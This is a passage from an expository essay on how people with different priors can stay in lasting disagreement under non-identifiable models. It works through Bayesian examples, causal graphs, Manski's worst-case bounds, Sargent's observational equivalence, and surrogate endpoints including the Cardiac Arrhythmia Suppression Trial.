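To put numbers on the paper's example, suppose Ruth is 99% sure that signals match the state (a in A, b in B) between 74.5% and 75.5% of the time. Karl is 99% sure that they match it between 76.5% and 77.5% of the time. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the signals are uninformative, in which case any share of a signals is equally likely in either state. Their priors for A are again 2/3 and 1/3.

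If the share of a's settles at 75%, Ruth takes the signals to favour A by about 9,900 to 1 and becomes practically certain of it. Karl did not expect a share of 75% in either state, so he concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to his prior of 1/3. At 77%, Karl becomes certain and Ruth returns to 2/3. If the share settles at a value neither expected, such as 60%, both return to their priors. Whatever the long-run share, they end up at least about 33 percentage points apart.

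Before any signals arrive, Ruth is 99% sure that the share will be close to 75% or 25%, and therefore that she will learn the truth. She also knows what Karl believes, so she is just as sure that he will dismiss the signals. Karl expects the same with the roles reversed. If the state is A, which Ruth considers 2/3 likely, she expects her confidence in A to end near 100% while Karl's stays at 1/3, a gap of 2/3. If the state is B, she expects hers to end near zero, a gap of 1/3. Her expected gap is therefore about 5/9, and so is Karl's.

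Aumann's theorem that people cannot agree to disagree applies only to people who start from the same prior, so it does not rule this out. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006), calls its result "agreement to eventually disagree". It also proves that if two people interpret every long-run share differently enough, then for some priors the same signals are certain to move their beliefs further apart.

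The general theorem establishes that for every model in which people are certain about the signals, there is some way to add a vanishingly small doubt that leaves a substantial, permanent disagreement, but not that every small doubt has this effect. In the example, Ruth's and Karl's expected shares must differ by more than their margins of error, though the difference and the margins can both be tiny, and their confidence drops abruptly at the edge of each margin. Acemoglu and colleagues show that smoother beliefs can produce nearly the same result. They also show that lasting disagreement is still possible between people for whom a higher share of a's never counts against A, but each person then expects it only with substantial probability, not near certainty.

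### Which doubts prevent agreement?

The answer often depends on the tails of people's beliefs, meaning how quickly the probabilities they assign fall with distance from their best guess. Suppose Ruth's best guess is that signals match the state 60% of the time, and Karl's is 80%. If the state is A and Ruth is right, 60% of signals will be a's. Karl expected 80% a's in state A and 20% in state B, so his best guess was off by 20 points if the state is A and by 40 points if it is B. Whether he learns that the state is A depends on how much more probable he considers the smaller error.

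Suppose Karl's errors follow a normal distribution, whose tails fall at least exponentially fast. He considers the smaller error about 400 times as probable as the larger one if the standard deviation is 10 points, and about 26 billion times as probable if it is 5 points. As his doubts shrink, the signals become overwhelming evidence for A, and he agrees with Ruth.

Polynomial tails fall more slowly. If the density is inversely proportional to the square of the error, an error of 20 points is four times as probable as one of 40 points, however much the whole distribution narrows. If both people started at 50%, Ruth ends near 100% and Karl at 80%, and this 20-point gap remains even as their doubts become vanishingly small. In general, if the density is inversely proportional to the error raised to the power α, an error of y is (x / y)^α times as probable as a larger error of x.

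Polynomial tails can arise from ordinary beliefs. Acemoglu and colleagues note that someone who believes in a normal distribution but is unsure of its variance can end up with a t-distribution, which has such tails. But in this family of beliefs, the lasting gap is small when the best guesses are close. With guesses of 75% and 77% and the same square law, it would be about 0.15 percentage points. A large gap requires either substantially different expectations about the signals or abrupt drops in confidence like those in the earlier example.

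### A long spell of agreement

People may agree closely for a long time before they disagree. In the next table, Ruth and Karl again guess 75% and 77%, and we assume that exactly 75% of the signals are a's.

| Signals seen | Ruth: state is A | Karl: state is A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 99.8% |
| 5,000 | nearly 100% | 97% |
| 11,000 | nearly 100% | 51% |
| 20,000 | nearly 100% | 33% |

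After a hundred signals, it is clear that a's are much more common than b's, and both people take this as evidence for A. Karl needs thousands of signals to tell that the share of a's is 75% and not 77%, and he then begins to distrust everything he had inferred from them. Anyone who checked on the two between the 100th signal and the 5,000th would have thought the question was settled.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a period of agreement can last arbitrarily long if the doubts are small enough. It can also be short. In a version of the example where people knew the frequencies to within about a thousandth, the expected disagreement first fell, then grew rapidly after about 30 observations and eventually approached 5/9. Disagreement starts growing sooner when the expected shares are further apart.

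Ruth and Karl follow Bayes' rule throughout, but people who take shortcuts can come to disagree much more. Loh and Phelan (2017) show this in *Dimensionality and Disagreement* with a model of gambling machines. Suppose there are two machines, and a player sees only the total number of payouts from both in each round. A good machine pays out 90% of the time and a bad one 10%. The player initially gives the left machine a 60% chance of being good and the right one a 40% chance. Round after round, the total is one.

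A total of one is equally likely whether only the left machine is good or only the right one, so the odds between these two hypotheses stay at 9 to 4. The player's probability that the left machine is good should rise to 69% and stop. But if the player remembers only the two separate percentages and treats the machines as independent each time, that probability rises to 66%, 75% and 85% in the first three rounds and continues towards 100%, because the player counts the original hunch again in every round. Another player who does the same but starts with a slight preference for the right machine becomes certain of the opposite. In Loh and Phelan's model, this disagreement is likely when ambiguous results are common, but the players learn the truth when clear results, such as two payouts or none, are frequent enough.

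### Is non-identifiability a problem for Bayesians?

Bayesian statisticians argued for a long time about how to interpret quantities like θ. According to *How likelihood and identification went Bayesian*, they at first disagreed about whether identification was a matter of the prior, the likelihood or the posterior.

Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulties in the Bayesian approach". In the passage, which Gustafson reproduces in *Concluding Thoughts*, Lindley explains that the data leave the conditional distribution of an unidentifiable parameter unchanged but can change its overall distribution through the other parameters. Joseph Kadane observed a few years later that identification is a property of the likelihood, and so is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. The two views are compatible, because Bayes' rule still produces a posterior for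 θ even though the prior adds no information to the data.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, described a drawback of Lindley's approach. The analysis always works if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to 1, but the data will provide no information about some quantities. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) makes the same point. With an improper prior, even the calculation can fail. Suppose the data reveal only the sum of two numbers, and the analyst starts by treating all pairs of numbers as equally likely. However much data arrive, pairs with the same sum remain equally likely. These pairs form an endless line, so no equal probabilities for them can add up to 1.

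Some Bayesians have gone further than Lindley. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, quote Eberly and Carlin's claim that, with proper priors, "every parameter can be well estimated". The clinic is a counterexample, because Ruth's 90% and Karl's 20% are both proper posteriors based on unlimited data, but they cannot both be good estimates of whether the syrup works. San Martín and González prove that all learning in a Bayesian model is about the minimal sufficient parameter, the least one needs to know to give the probabilities of the data, which in the clinic is the recovery rate. San Martín (2018), in *Identifiability of structural characteristics*, complained that most Bayesian statisticians still "pretend" that the problem causes no real difficulty.

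Jean-Pierre Florens and Anna Simoni, in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, accept that data cannot revise beliefs about θ once φ is given, but they describe cases where φ already determines θ. Suppose φ is an entire random curve and θ is the scale of the process that generated it. The jaggedness of one complete curve can determine the scale exactly, so p(θ | φ) gives all its probability to a single value. This helps only people who already believe that a process of that type generated the curve. Florens and Simoni call this kind of identification "completely artificial" in models with finitely many parameters, where the analyst can get it only by ruling out most possibilities in advance, for instance by assuming that two unknown numbers are equal when the data determine only their sum.

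Recent work more often separates what the data establish from what the prior adds. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, recommend a posterior for the identified set. Suppose a survey records incomes only in brackets, and unlimited data would show only that average income lies between $30,000 and $40,000. That range is the identified set. As the sample grows, the prior stops affecting the estimated limits, but it continues to affect which values between them seem most likely. Someone who considers all of them equally likely will report a central 90% interval from $30,500 to $39,500. If the true average is $30,200, that interval will miss it in every large sample. Liao and Simoni avoid this problem by constructing intervals for the whole identified set. In large samples, these intervals cover the true set at least as often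 as their stated level, and they require no prior about where in the set the true average lies.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Tamer and Walker, 2026) extends this approach to models of choices. The prior concerns only how often people or firms make each choice in given circumstances, which the data can reveal. Each possible set of these frequencies implies an identified set for the underlying quantities, such as the payoffs that lead firms to enter a market. With enough data, the posterior concentrates around the true identified set, and the prior's influence on it becomes negligible. The identified set can also turn out to be empty, which shows that the model is faulty because no values of the underlying quantities fit the observed choices. For the clinic, this method would give a recovery rate of 0.8 and leave both causes possible.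 Ruth and Karl could both accept that result, but the clinic still would not know whether to keep buying syrup.

### Is such a disagreement empty?

Ruth and Karl agree only on predictions about the data they have been collecting, which cover patients who take the syrup. They still disagree about how many would recover without it, and the clinic's decision depends on that number.

Suppose 50% of patients would recover within a week without the syrup if cause A is right, and 80% still would if cause B is right. Ruth then expects the syrup to raise the recovery rate by 27 percentage points (90% of 30), and Karl expects 6. If the clinic values a recovery at $100 and a dose costs $10, Ruth would keep buying the syrup and Karl would stop. Both would keep buying at $5 a dose and stop at $30, so their disagreement affects the decision only at prices between $6 and $27.

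Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar reply. Economists who evaluate a policy want to know what that policy will do, not how often other researchers will publish favourable estimates of similar policies. The 2006 version adds the example of Iraq, where the dispute was over whether the country had weapons of mass destruction, not how often news about them would appear.

They also show that such disagreements can change behaviour in a market. Karl owns an asset that will pay 1 if the state is A and nothing if it is B. He values it at 1/3 and Ruth values it at 2/3. She can make him a final offer now, or wait until both have seen a long series of signals. If both are certain how to read the signals, they will value the asset equally afterwards and she will gain nothing by waiting, so she buys now for 1/3 and expects to gain 1/3. If they have the small doubts described earlier, she prefers to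 wait. She thinks there is a 2/3 chance that she will learn the asset will pay 1 while Karl, unconvinced by the signals, is still willing to sell for 1/3. She would then gain 2/3, so her expected gain from waiting is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9.

The payment in the market eventually shows who was right, but nothing in the clinic will as long as every patient gets the syrup. Acemoglu and colleagues compare their result with work by Fudenberg and Levine on games, in which players can keep superstitions about what would happen if they acted differently because they never try it. If Karl ran the clinic, he would stop the syrup and soon find out whether he was wrong, whereas Ruth would keep giving it and learn nothing more about the cause.

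The objection is more persuasive when neither a choice nor anything people care about depends on θ. If the coin has been melted down and the reporter is dead, Ruth and Karl may well decide that their dispute isn't worth continuing. But an outcome can matter to people who will never observe it. Parents who buy life insurance care whether it will pay out, though they won't be there to see it. Similarly, Ruth and Karl may never learn whether their far-future intervention was worth +10 or −10, but the difference will affect whoever is alive then.

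## When do the same data allow an action to help or to harm?

Two hypotheses can predict exactly the same observations even though one implies that an action helps and the other implies that it harms. This can happen with only two measured variables, and it is worse than what Karl feared in the clinic, which was that the syrup did nothing.

### One correlation, two signs

Suppose a survey records how much of a vitamin supplement people take (X) and how healthy they are (Y). It measures both in standard deviations from the average, so each has variance 1. The covariance is 0.3, which means that people who take one unit more are on average 0.3 units healthier. One explanation is that the supplement works:

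Y = 0.3X + noise

Another is that a hidden variable U, say income, leads people to take more of the supplement and also improves their health, while the supplement itself does slight harm:

X = 0.8U + noise
Y = −0.2X + 0.625U + noise

If U also has variance 1, the supplement contributes −0.2 to the covariance and income contributes 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, so the total is again 0.3. X and Y have variance 1 in both models if the noise in Y has variance 0.91 in the helpful model and about 0.77 in the harmful one, and the noise in X has variance 0.36 in the harmful model. If all the variables are also normal with mean zero, the two models give the same probability to every possible survey, because a normal distribution depends only on means, variances and covariances.

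Suppose a government gives everyone one extra unit of the supplement. Nobody's income changes, so average health rises by 0.3 in the helpful model and falls by 0.2 in the harmful one.

The supplement could have any effect b if income contributes the remaining 0.3 − b to the covariance, so the identified set is the whole number line. But extreme effects require a very strong hidden cause. An effect of −5 would require income to account for at least 97% of the variation in supplement use, and any negative effect would require it to account for more than 9%. Someone who is confident that income accounts for less than 9% can therefore conclude that the supplement helps. As in the clinic, the data determine only φ, which here is the covariance, and any further conclusion about the effect depends on the prior.

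### Causal graphs and Markov equivalence

Researchers often draw such models as causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The usual kind is a directed acyclic graph, where following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) lists three sources of correlation: one variable affects the other, a hidden cause affects both, or both affect who gets into the sample. For example, obesity might be correlated with mortality because it worsens heart disease. An illness that causes weight loss and shortens life would also link weight to mortality. Among hospital patients, the correlation could be reversed, because underweight patients are often there with a serious disease.

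Some graphs leave different traces in the data and others do not. Suppose exercise, sleep and mood are all correlated, but exercise and mood are unrelated among people who sleep equally well. Three graphs imply this pattern:

- exercise → sleep → mood
- exercise ← sleep ← mood
- exercise ← sleep → mood

These graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independences. A fourth graph, exercise → sleep ← mood, implies the opposite pattern. Exercise and mood would be unrelated in the population but related among people who sleep equally well, since someone who sleeps well without exercising is probably in a good mood. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same collisions, in which two unconnected variables both point at a third. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential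 Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) uses this result to explain why observational data usually yield only a class of graphs.

When effects are linear and noise is normal, the likelihood cannot distinguish between causal graphs in the same Markov equivalence class, as *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) points out. Other assumptions about the form of the relations can sometimes determine which way the arrows point. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) gives the example of additive noise models, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. The inferred directions are then only as credible as the assumed form. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) found that these classes can be large when graphs have few arrows, so the problem is not confined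 to small examples.

Occasionally the equivalence class is enough to identify an effect. Suppose the researchers also record street noise, which affects sleep and is unrelated to exercise. Exercise and noise now collide at sleep, and the researchers can detect this from the data. The arrow between sleep and mood must point to mood, because otherwise exercise and mood would collide at sleep too. The researchers can therefore identify the effect of sleep on mood without an experiment. *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (2025) cites a general criterion by Perkovic for when this is possible. However, the argument assumes that sleep and mood have no hidden common cause, and a hidden common cause made the supplement's effect ambiguous.

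### How randomisation separates the models

If researchers assign the supplement at random, income no longer influences who takes it, so the covariance between dose and health comes only from the supplement's effect. The table also includes a third explanation, in which healthy people take more of the supplement and it has no effect on them.

| | Supplement helps | Income hides harm | Health affects use |
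|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance in the survey | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Covariance when researchers assign doses at random | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

By Savage's measure of information, if the supplement helps, about 38 participants would typically produce odds of 100 to 1 against the harmful model.

What the researchers can learn depends on which variable they randomise. If they could randomise sleep, they would distinguish all three graphs, because changing sleep would affect only mood in one, only exercise in another, and both in the third. Randomising exercise would show whether it affects sleep or mood, but if it does not, two graphs would remain possible. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) gives a similar example, in which interventions on chosen variables shrink the equivalence class but cannot distinguish two of the three graphs.

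Randomisation can also mislead if the records are selective. Carey and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing two fair coins independently and keeping only the pairs that match. The file looks the same as if a hidden cause made both coins land the same way. If someone then forces the first coin to land tails, every second coin in the selective file is tails too, whereas under a hidden common cause the second coin would still land heads half the time. The intervention distinguishes the two explanations, but anyone unaware of the selection would infer that the first coin controls the second. Something similar can happen in a medical trial if patients drop out for reasons connected with both their treatment and their health. Dominitz and Manski (2025) emphasise in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that a larger trial with the same dropout problem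 doesn't help. Researchers need a different kind of data or an assumption about the missing patients. They also need to wait for the outcome or accept a surrogate, a short-run outcome measured in its place.

### Manski's worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski asked in 1990 what researchers can learn about a treatment if they assume nothing about who chose it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reviews the method. Suppose half the patients in a large population take a treatment. Of these, 70% recover, compared with 40% of the untreated. The records show only one of each patient's two possible outcomes, which leaves four groups:

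| Group | Share of all patients | Possible effect of treatment on them |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 35% | helped or made no difference |
| Untreated, did not recover | 30% | would have helped or made no difference |
| Treated, did not recover | 15% | harmed or made no difference |
| Untreated, recovered | 20% | would have harmed or made no difference |

In the best case, treatment helps everyone it could have helped and harms nobody, so the average effect of treating everyone instead of no one is 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65. In the worst case, it harms everyone it could have harmed and helps nobody, so the average effect is −(0.15 + 0.20) = −0.35. A simple comparison of recovery rates suggests an effect of 0.30.

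In general, let p be the share of people treated, s₁ the success rate among the treated and s₀ the success rate among the untreated. Then

−[p(1 − s₁) + (1 − p)s₀] ≤ average effect ≤ ps₁ + (1 − p)(1 − s₀)

The right side is the share of people whom treatment could have helped, and the expression in square brackets is the share whom it could have harmed. Everyone belongs to exactly one of these groups, so the shares add up to 1, which is the width of the interval. Neither share can be negative, so the interval always includes zero. Without data, the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range. But for a yes-or-no outcome, the data alone can never show that a treatment helps or harms on average.

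### Which assumptions narrow the bounds?

To get a narrower interval, researchers need identifying assumptions, which connect the outcomes they see to those they don't. Here is what several such assumptions imply for the same recovery rates:

| Added assumption | Average effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.35 to 0.65 |
| Treatment never harms anyone | 0 to 0.65 |
| Those who took the treatment would do at least as well on average as the others, with or without it | −0.35 to 0.30 |
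| Those who took the treatment would do no better on average than the others, with or without it | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Both groups would do equally well on average, with or without it | exactly 0.30 |

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the assumption that treatment never harms anyone as one way to improve the bounds, but this is of little use to someone who wants to know whether treatment harms people. The assumptions in the next two rows are about who seeks treatment. The recovery rates fit both, but a doctor who thinks the sicker patients sought treatment can conclude that the effect is at least 0.30, while one who thinks the healthier patients did can't rule out harm. The last assumption holds in a well-run randomised trial but is often hard to defend elsewhere.

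Variation between places can sometimes show whether a treatment helps or harms on average, under a weaker assumption. Suppose the patients come from two clinics of equal size, one of which treats 90% of its patients and the other 10%, with the same recovery rates as before at each. The only assumption needed is that patients at the two clinics would respond equally well on average. At the first clinic, only a tenth of the outcomes under treatment are unseen, so between 63% and 73% of patients would recover if everyone took the treatment. Likewise, the second clinic's data imply that between 36% and 46% would recover if nobody did. The average effect must therefore be positive, between 0.17 and 0.37.

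Economists call the clinic in this method an instrumental variable. The final bounds are the overlap of the bounds from each clinic, and the narrowest interval does not always narrow them the most. In Manski's example, the bounds on the chance of survival from three clinicians' records are 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. The overlap is 0.5 to 0.6, and it would be the same without the first interval, the narrowest of the three.

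Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each assumption narrows the bounds, so that readers can stop at the last assumption they accept. The statistician William Cochran helped propose similar worst-case bounds for missing survey answers in 1954, but later considered them too wide to be useful. Many economists instead estimate the effect on a subgroup for which they can defend a precise answer, such as people whose treatment depended on which clinic they attended. Manski objects that this sacrifices relevance for certainty. For someone deciding whether to treat the whole population, a wide interval at least shows that the disagreement is about who sought treatment, which researchers could investigate.

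Researchers who treat a convenient assumption as exact can become certain of the wrong answer. Ellis and Spiegler (2025), in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, model a research community that accepts a study only if its identifying assumption seems close enough to the truth, and then updates as if the assumption were exactly true. In one example, experiments measure a behavioural effect plus some contamination, such as the subjects' wish to impress an observer. Suppose the true effect is −0.2, the full contamination is 2, and on average a quarter of it gets into the accepted experiments. The results average −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, and the community becomes certain that the effect is positive. As it grows more confident, its standards rise and it accepts fewer experiments, but this doesn't correct the error.

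### Sargent's two theories of unemployment

In the 1970s, economists disagreed about whether a central bank could reduce unemployment by systematically expanding the money supply in bad times. Some thought it could. Others combined a "natural rate" of unemployment with rational expectations and concluded that only unexpected changes in money affect unemployment, because people adjust to the changes they foresee. Sargent (1976) showed in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* that data from a single policy regime cannot distinguish the two theories.

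A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why. Let yₜ be output in year t relative to normal, which falls when unemployment rises, and let mₜ be the money supply relative to its trend. The bank follows the rule

mₜ = −0.4yₜ₋₁ + random variation

so it expands the money supply after a bad year. The two theories are:

All money matters: yₜ = 0.8yₜ₋₁ + 0.5mₜ + uₜ
Only surprises matter: yₜ = 0.6yₜ₋₁ + 0.5(mₜ − expected mₜ) + uₜ

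People who know the rule expect mₜ to be −0.4yₜ₋₁. Substituting this into the surprise equation gives the other equation, with the same error uₜ in every year. So the two theories fit the data equally well, no matter how long the bank keeps its rule.

Now suppose the bank announces a stronger response, mₜ = −1.6yₜ₋₁, without random variation, and output was 1% below normal last year. If all money matters, the extra money offsets the shortfall and output should return to normal. If only surprises matter, the announced change has no effect and output should be 0.6% below normal, just as under the old rule. In that case, the new rule does harm if large swings in the money supply are themselves harmful.

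A secret trial would not reveal which theory is right. If people still expected the old response, the extra money would surprise them, and output would return to normal under either theory. The theories predict different outcomes only once people notice the change. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites the related argument that responses estimated from past data may remain valid for policy changes too modest for the public to notice soon. Such estimates help forecast the early effects of a small change, but early success is then weak evidence about the effects of a permanent one.

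To separate the theories, economists need evidence from different policy regimes, in different periods or countries. *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* describes such a test by Sargent and Salih Neftci. They found that the rule for US monetary policy had changed in 1965 and checked which equation stayed the same across the change. If the equation in which all money matters had been stable, there would have been only a 0.2% chance of a discrepancy as large as the one they found. For the surprise equation, the chance was 6.2%. Data from 1919 to 1940, with a break after 1929, gave 0.8% and 7.6%. The surprise equation passed the conventional 5% test both times, but only narrowly. Sargent called the evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular" and noted that neither equation need be stable.

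Even a clear result would apply only to past policy changes. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) cites Engle, Hendry and Richard's point that stability across all possible changes "must remain a conjecture until refuted". Economists also disagree about how well the tests work. Glenn Rudebusch found no shifts after policy changes and thought it unlikely that the test was too weak, whereas Jesper Lindé argued that a common test cannot detect the problem in small samples.

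Successful policy can also make its effect hard to see. In the example, if all money matters, the stronger rule removes all variation in output except the unpredictable errors, so money and output in the same year become uncorrelated. Someone who saw only those years might conclude that money has no influence on output, even though money is keeping output steady.

### Interventions on a single history

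Randomised trials and comparisons of policy regimes both require more than one case. A policy that takes effect worldwide on a single date leaves no untreated group. People can compare the world before and after, but they have to assume what would have happened without the policy.

Suppose the whole world adopts a policy, and a century later everyone rates the outcome at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the policy, the outcome could have been anything from 0 to 100, so the policy's effect lies between −40 and +60. These are Manski's bounds for the case where everyone is treated, and the interval is as wide as the scale. Measuring the outcome more accurately doesn't narrow the interval, because the outcome without the policy is still unknown. Manski gives the example of climate policy, where nobody can observe how the climate would have changed over the past century if greenhouse gas emissions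 had followed a different path.

Smaller trials may not show whether a global policy helps or harms. If half the world's countries cut their emissions, a comparison with the other half might find little difference in warming even if the cuts had slowed it everywhere, because all countries share one atmosphere. Manski's bounds for treatments rest on the assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, and global policies often violate it.

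Even a complete record of every event would not settle whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose every government adopts a rule meant to prevent financial crises, and no crisis occurs for fifty years. Perhaps the rule prevented two crises, or perhaps none was coming and the rule only slowed growth. The record would include every loan and every bankruptcy, but not the crises that would have happened without the rule. Khanzadeh and colleagues make this precise for causal models that reproduce the same observed state. Any intervention that distinguishes two such models must set at least one variable to a value it did not actually have, which nobody can do to past events.

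A causal model can supply the missing number, the outcome without the policy, and people can test parts of the model elsewhere, as physicists do when they measure how gases absorb heat. The models don't have to agree on that number to show whether the policy helped or harmed. It is enough that all the credible ones put it on the same side of the actual outcome. If higher is better and the models give 35, 45 and 55, an actual outcome of 60 means that the policy helped. A fourth credible model that gives 70 would make the answer uncertain again. In climate science, according to Manski, several dozen groups run their own models, historical data have not identified a best one, and nobody has shown that a model that fits the past well will also predict the future well.

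Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI based on machine learning will do better than people at problems of missing outcomes. A more capable analyst could build better models or notice a useful comparison that others had missed, but could not observe what would have happened under the action not taken.

Ruth and Karl's far-future intervention looked easier to judge because the table for their decision set the value of not intervening at 0. Anyone who lived to see an outcome of +10 would know that the intervention had helped. Suppose instead that Ruth believes the future would have been worth −5 without the intervention, and Karl believes it would have been worth +25. If both saw an outcome of +10, Ruth would conclude that the intervention had improved the future by 15, and Karl would conclude that it had made the future worse by 15.

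## Can short-run results stand in for long-run ones?

A randomised trial can show whether a treatment helps, but only after the outcome has occurred. Cancer researchers studying survival and economists studying lifetime earnings may have to wait decades, so many measure a surrogate instead, such as tumour size or first-year earnings. This often works, but it depends on assumptions they cannot test with short-run data. If those assumptions are false, a harmful treatment can look beneficial for as long as researchers measure only the surrogate.

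### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a surrogate should meet. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the long-run outcome. The condition is

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Once we know a person's surrogate, learning whether they had the treatment tells us nothing more about their long-run outcome.

Suppose a drug raises the share of patients with controlled blood pressure from 40% to 70%. Patients with controlled pressure have a 95% chance of surviving ten years, and the others have an 85% chance. If Prentice's condition holds, ten-year survival is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 85% = 89% without the drug and 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 85% = 92% with it. Researchers can predict this gain of 3 percentage points without waiting ten years.

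### How a good surrogate can hide a harmful treatment

Now suppose the drug also slowly damages the liver, which lowers survival by 5 percentage points at any blood pressure. Survival with the drug is then 87%, not 92%. The drug improves the surrogate, and patients with controlled pressure live longer in both groups, yet two more patients per hundred die with the drug than without it. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A trial that stops after the blood pressure readings will show 40% and 70% whether or not the drug damages the liver, so the two hypotheses are equivalent until the extra deaths begin.

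The paradox can also arise when a hidden factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that this can happen even in a randomised trial, because researchers randomise the treatment but not the surrogate. Perhaps robust people tend to have good blood pressure and long lives, while lowering blood pressure is slightly harmful. A drug that lowers it would then improve the readings but shorten lives, much as the vitamin supplement did in the model where income hid its harm.

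*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how hidden factors can break Prentice's condition even if the drug works only through blood pressure. Untreated patients with controlled pressure are mostly robust, but treated patients with the same readings include frail people whose pressure the drug brought under control. A forecast based on the untreated patients overstates the drug's benefit because it assumes the treated patients are equally robust.

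A treatment can also change the surrogate in people whom the change harms. Suppose that controlling blood pressure raises survival by 10 percentage points for 70% of patients and lowers it by 10 points for the other 30%. On average, control raises survival by 4 points. But a drug that controls pressure only in the second group raises the share of patients under control by 30 points and lowers average survival by 3 points.

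Prentice's condition does not rule out every reversal. Suppose survival depends only on a health score, and is 50% at a score of 20, 90% at 50 and 91% at 60. All patients start at 50. A treatment moves 80% of them up to 60 and the rest down to 20, so the average score rises to 52, but survival falls from 90% to about 83%. Researchers who looked at the whole distribution of scores would notice the problem, but problems at the level of individual patients would be harder to detect. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives an example in which Prentice's condition holds for the population and a paradox still occurs at the individual level.

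### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats predict sudden death and can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm, so doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them. After an encouraging pilot study, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a full trial in June 1987 to test whether the drugs also prevented deaths.

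According to Veeva's record of the trial, doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded. Only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress went on to the randomised stage, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate in everyone who took part. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the results for two of the drugs. Of the 1,498 patients, 432 received encainide, 323 received flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The deaths over an average of ten months were:

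| Cause of death | Either drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs died 2.4 times as often, mostly from the rhythm disturbances the drugs were supposed to prevent. The organisers had stopped both drugs in April 1989.

Other short-run measures would not have given a warning. Echt and colleagues found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks or other non-fatal events. Researchers could tell whether the treatment helped or harmed only by counting deaths over time and comparing them with a placebo group. A doctor whose patient died suddenly after a heart attack had little reason to suspect the drug, because sudden death was the known danger of the disease.

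Echt and colleagues did not know why the drugs killed people. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and a poor blood supply. It also argues that guidelines went too far in warning against similar drugs for other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. The warning might be right, but a result from patients who have had heart attacks can't establish it.

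Philosophers disagree about the lesson of this case. On the standard account, which *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* takes from Howick, it shows that statistical evidence is better than reasoning about mechanisms. Holman replies that the case is an instance of massive sponsorship bias by the drug industry, and so is weak evidence against mechanistic reasoning in general. On either view, the known mechanism was incomplete. Extra heartbeats did predict death, but the drugs did more than suppress them.

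### Combining several surrogates

One response is to measure more short-run outcomes, in the hope that together they capture every route by which a treatment works. Athey, Chetty and colleagues, in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a way to combine them. It requires two sets of data: an experiment that records the treatment and short-run outcomes, and older records that contain both short-run and long-run outcomes. From the older records, researchers estimate the average long-run outcome for people with given short-run outcomes S and background characteristics X:

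h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

This prediction is the surrogate index. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment and compare its average in the treated and control groups.

Suppose past records show that each extra dollar of first-year earnings goes with $10 more in lifetime earnings, and that having a job at the end of that year goes with a further $50,000. A training programme raises average first-year earnings by $1,000 and employment at the end of the year by 6 percentage points. The estimated effect on average lifetime earnings is 10 × $1,000 + 0.06 × $50,000 = $13,000.

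*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this method. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as randomly assigned, given X. Once we know S and X, also knowing the treatment must not help us predict the long-run outcome, which is Prentice's condition. And the relation between short-run and long-run outcomes must be the same in the experiment as in the older records. A well-run trial guarantees only the first assumption. The third would fail if, for example, a change in the economy made first-year earnings less predictive of later earnings.

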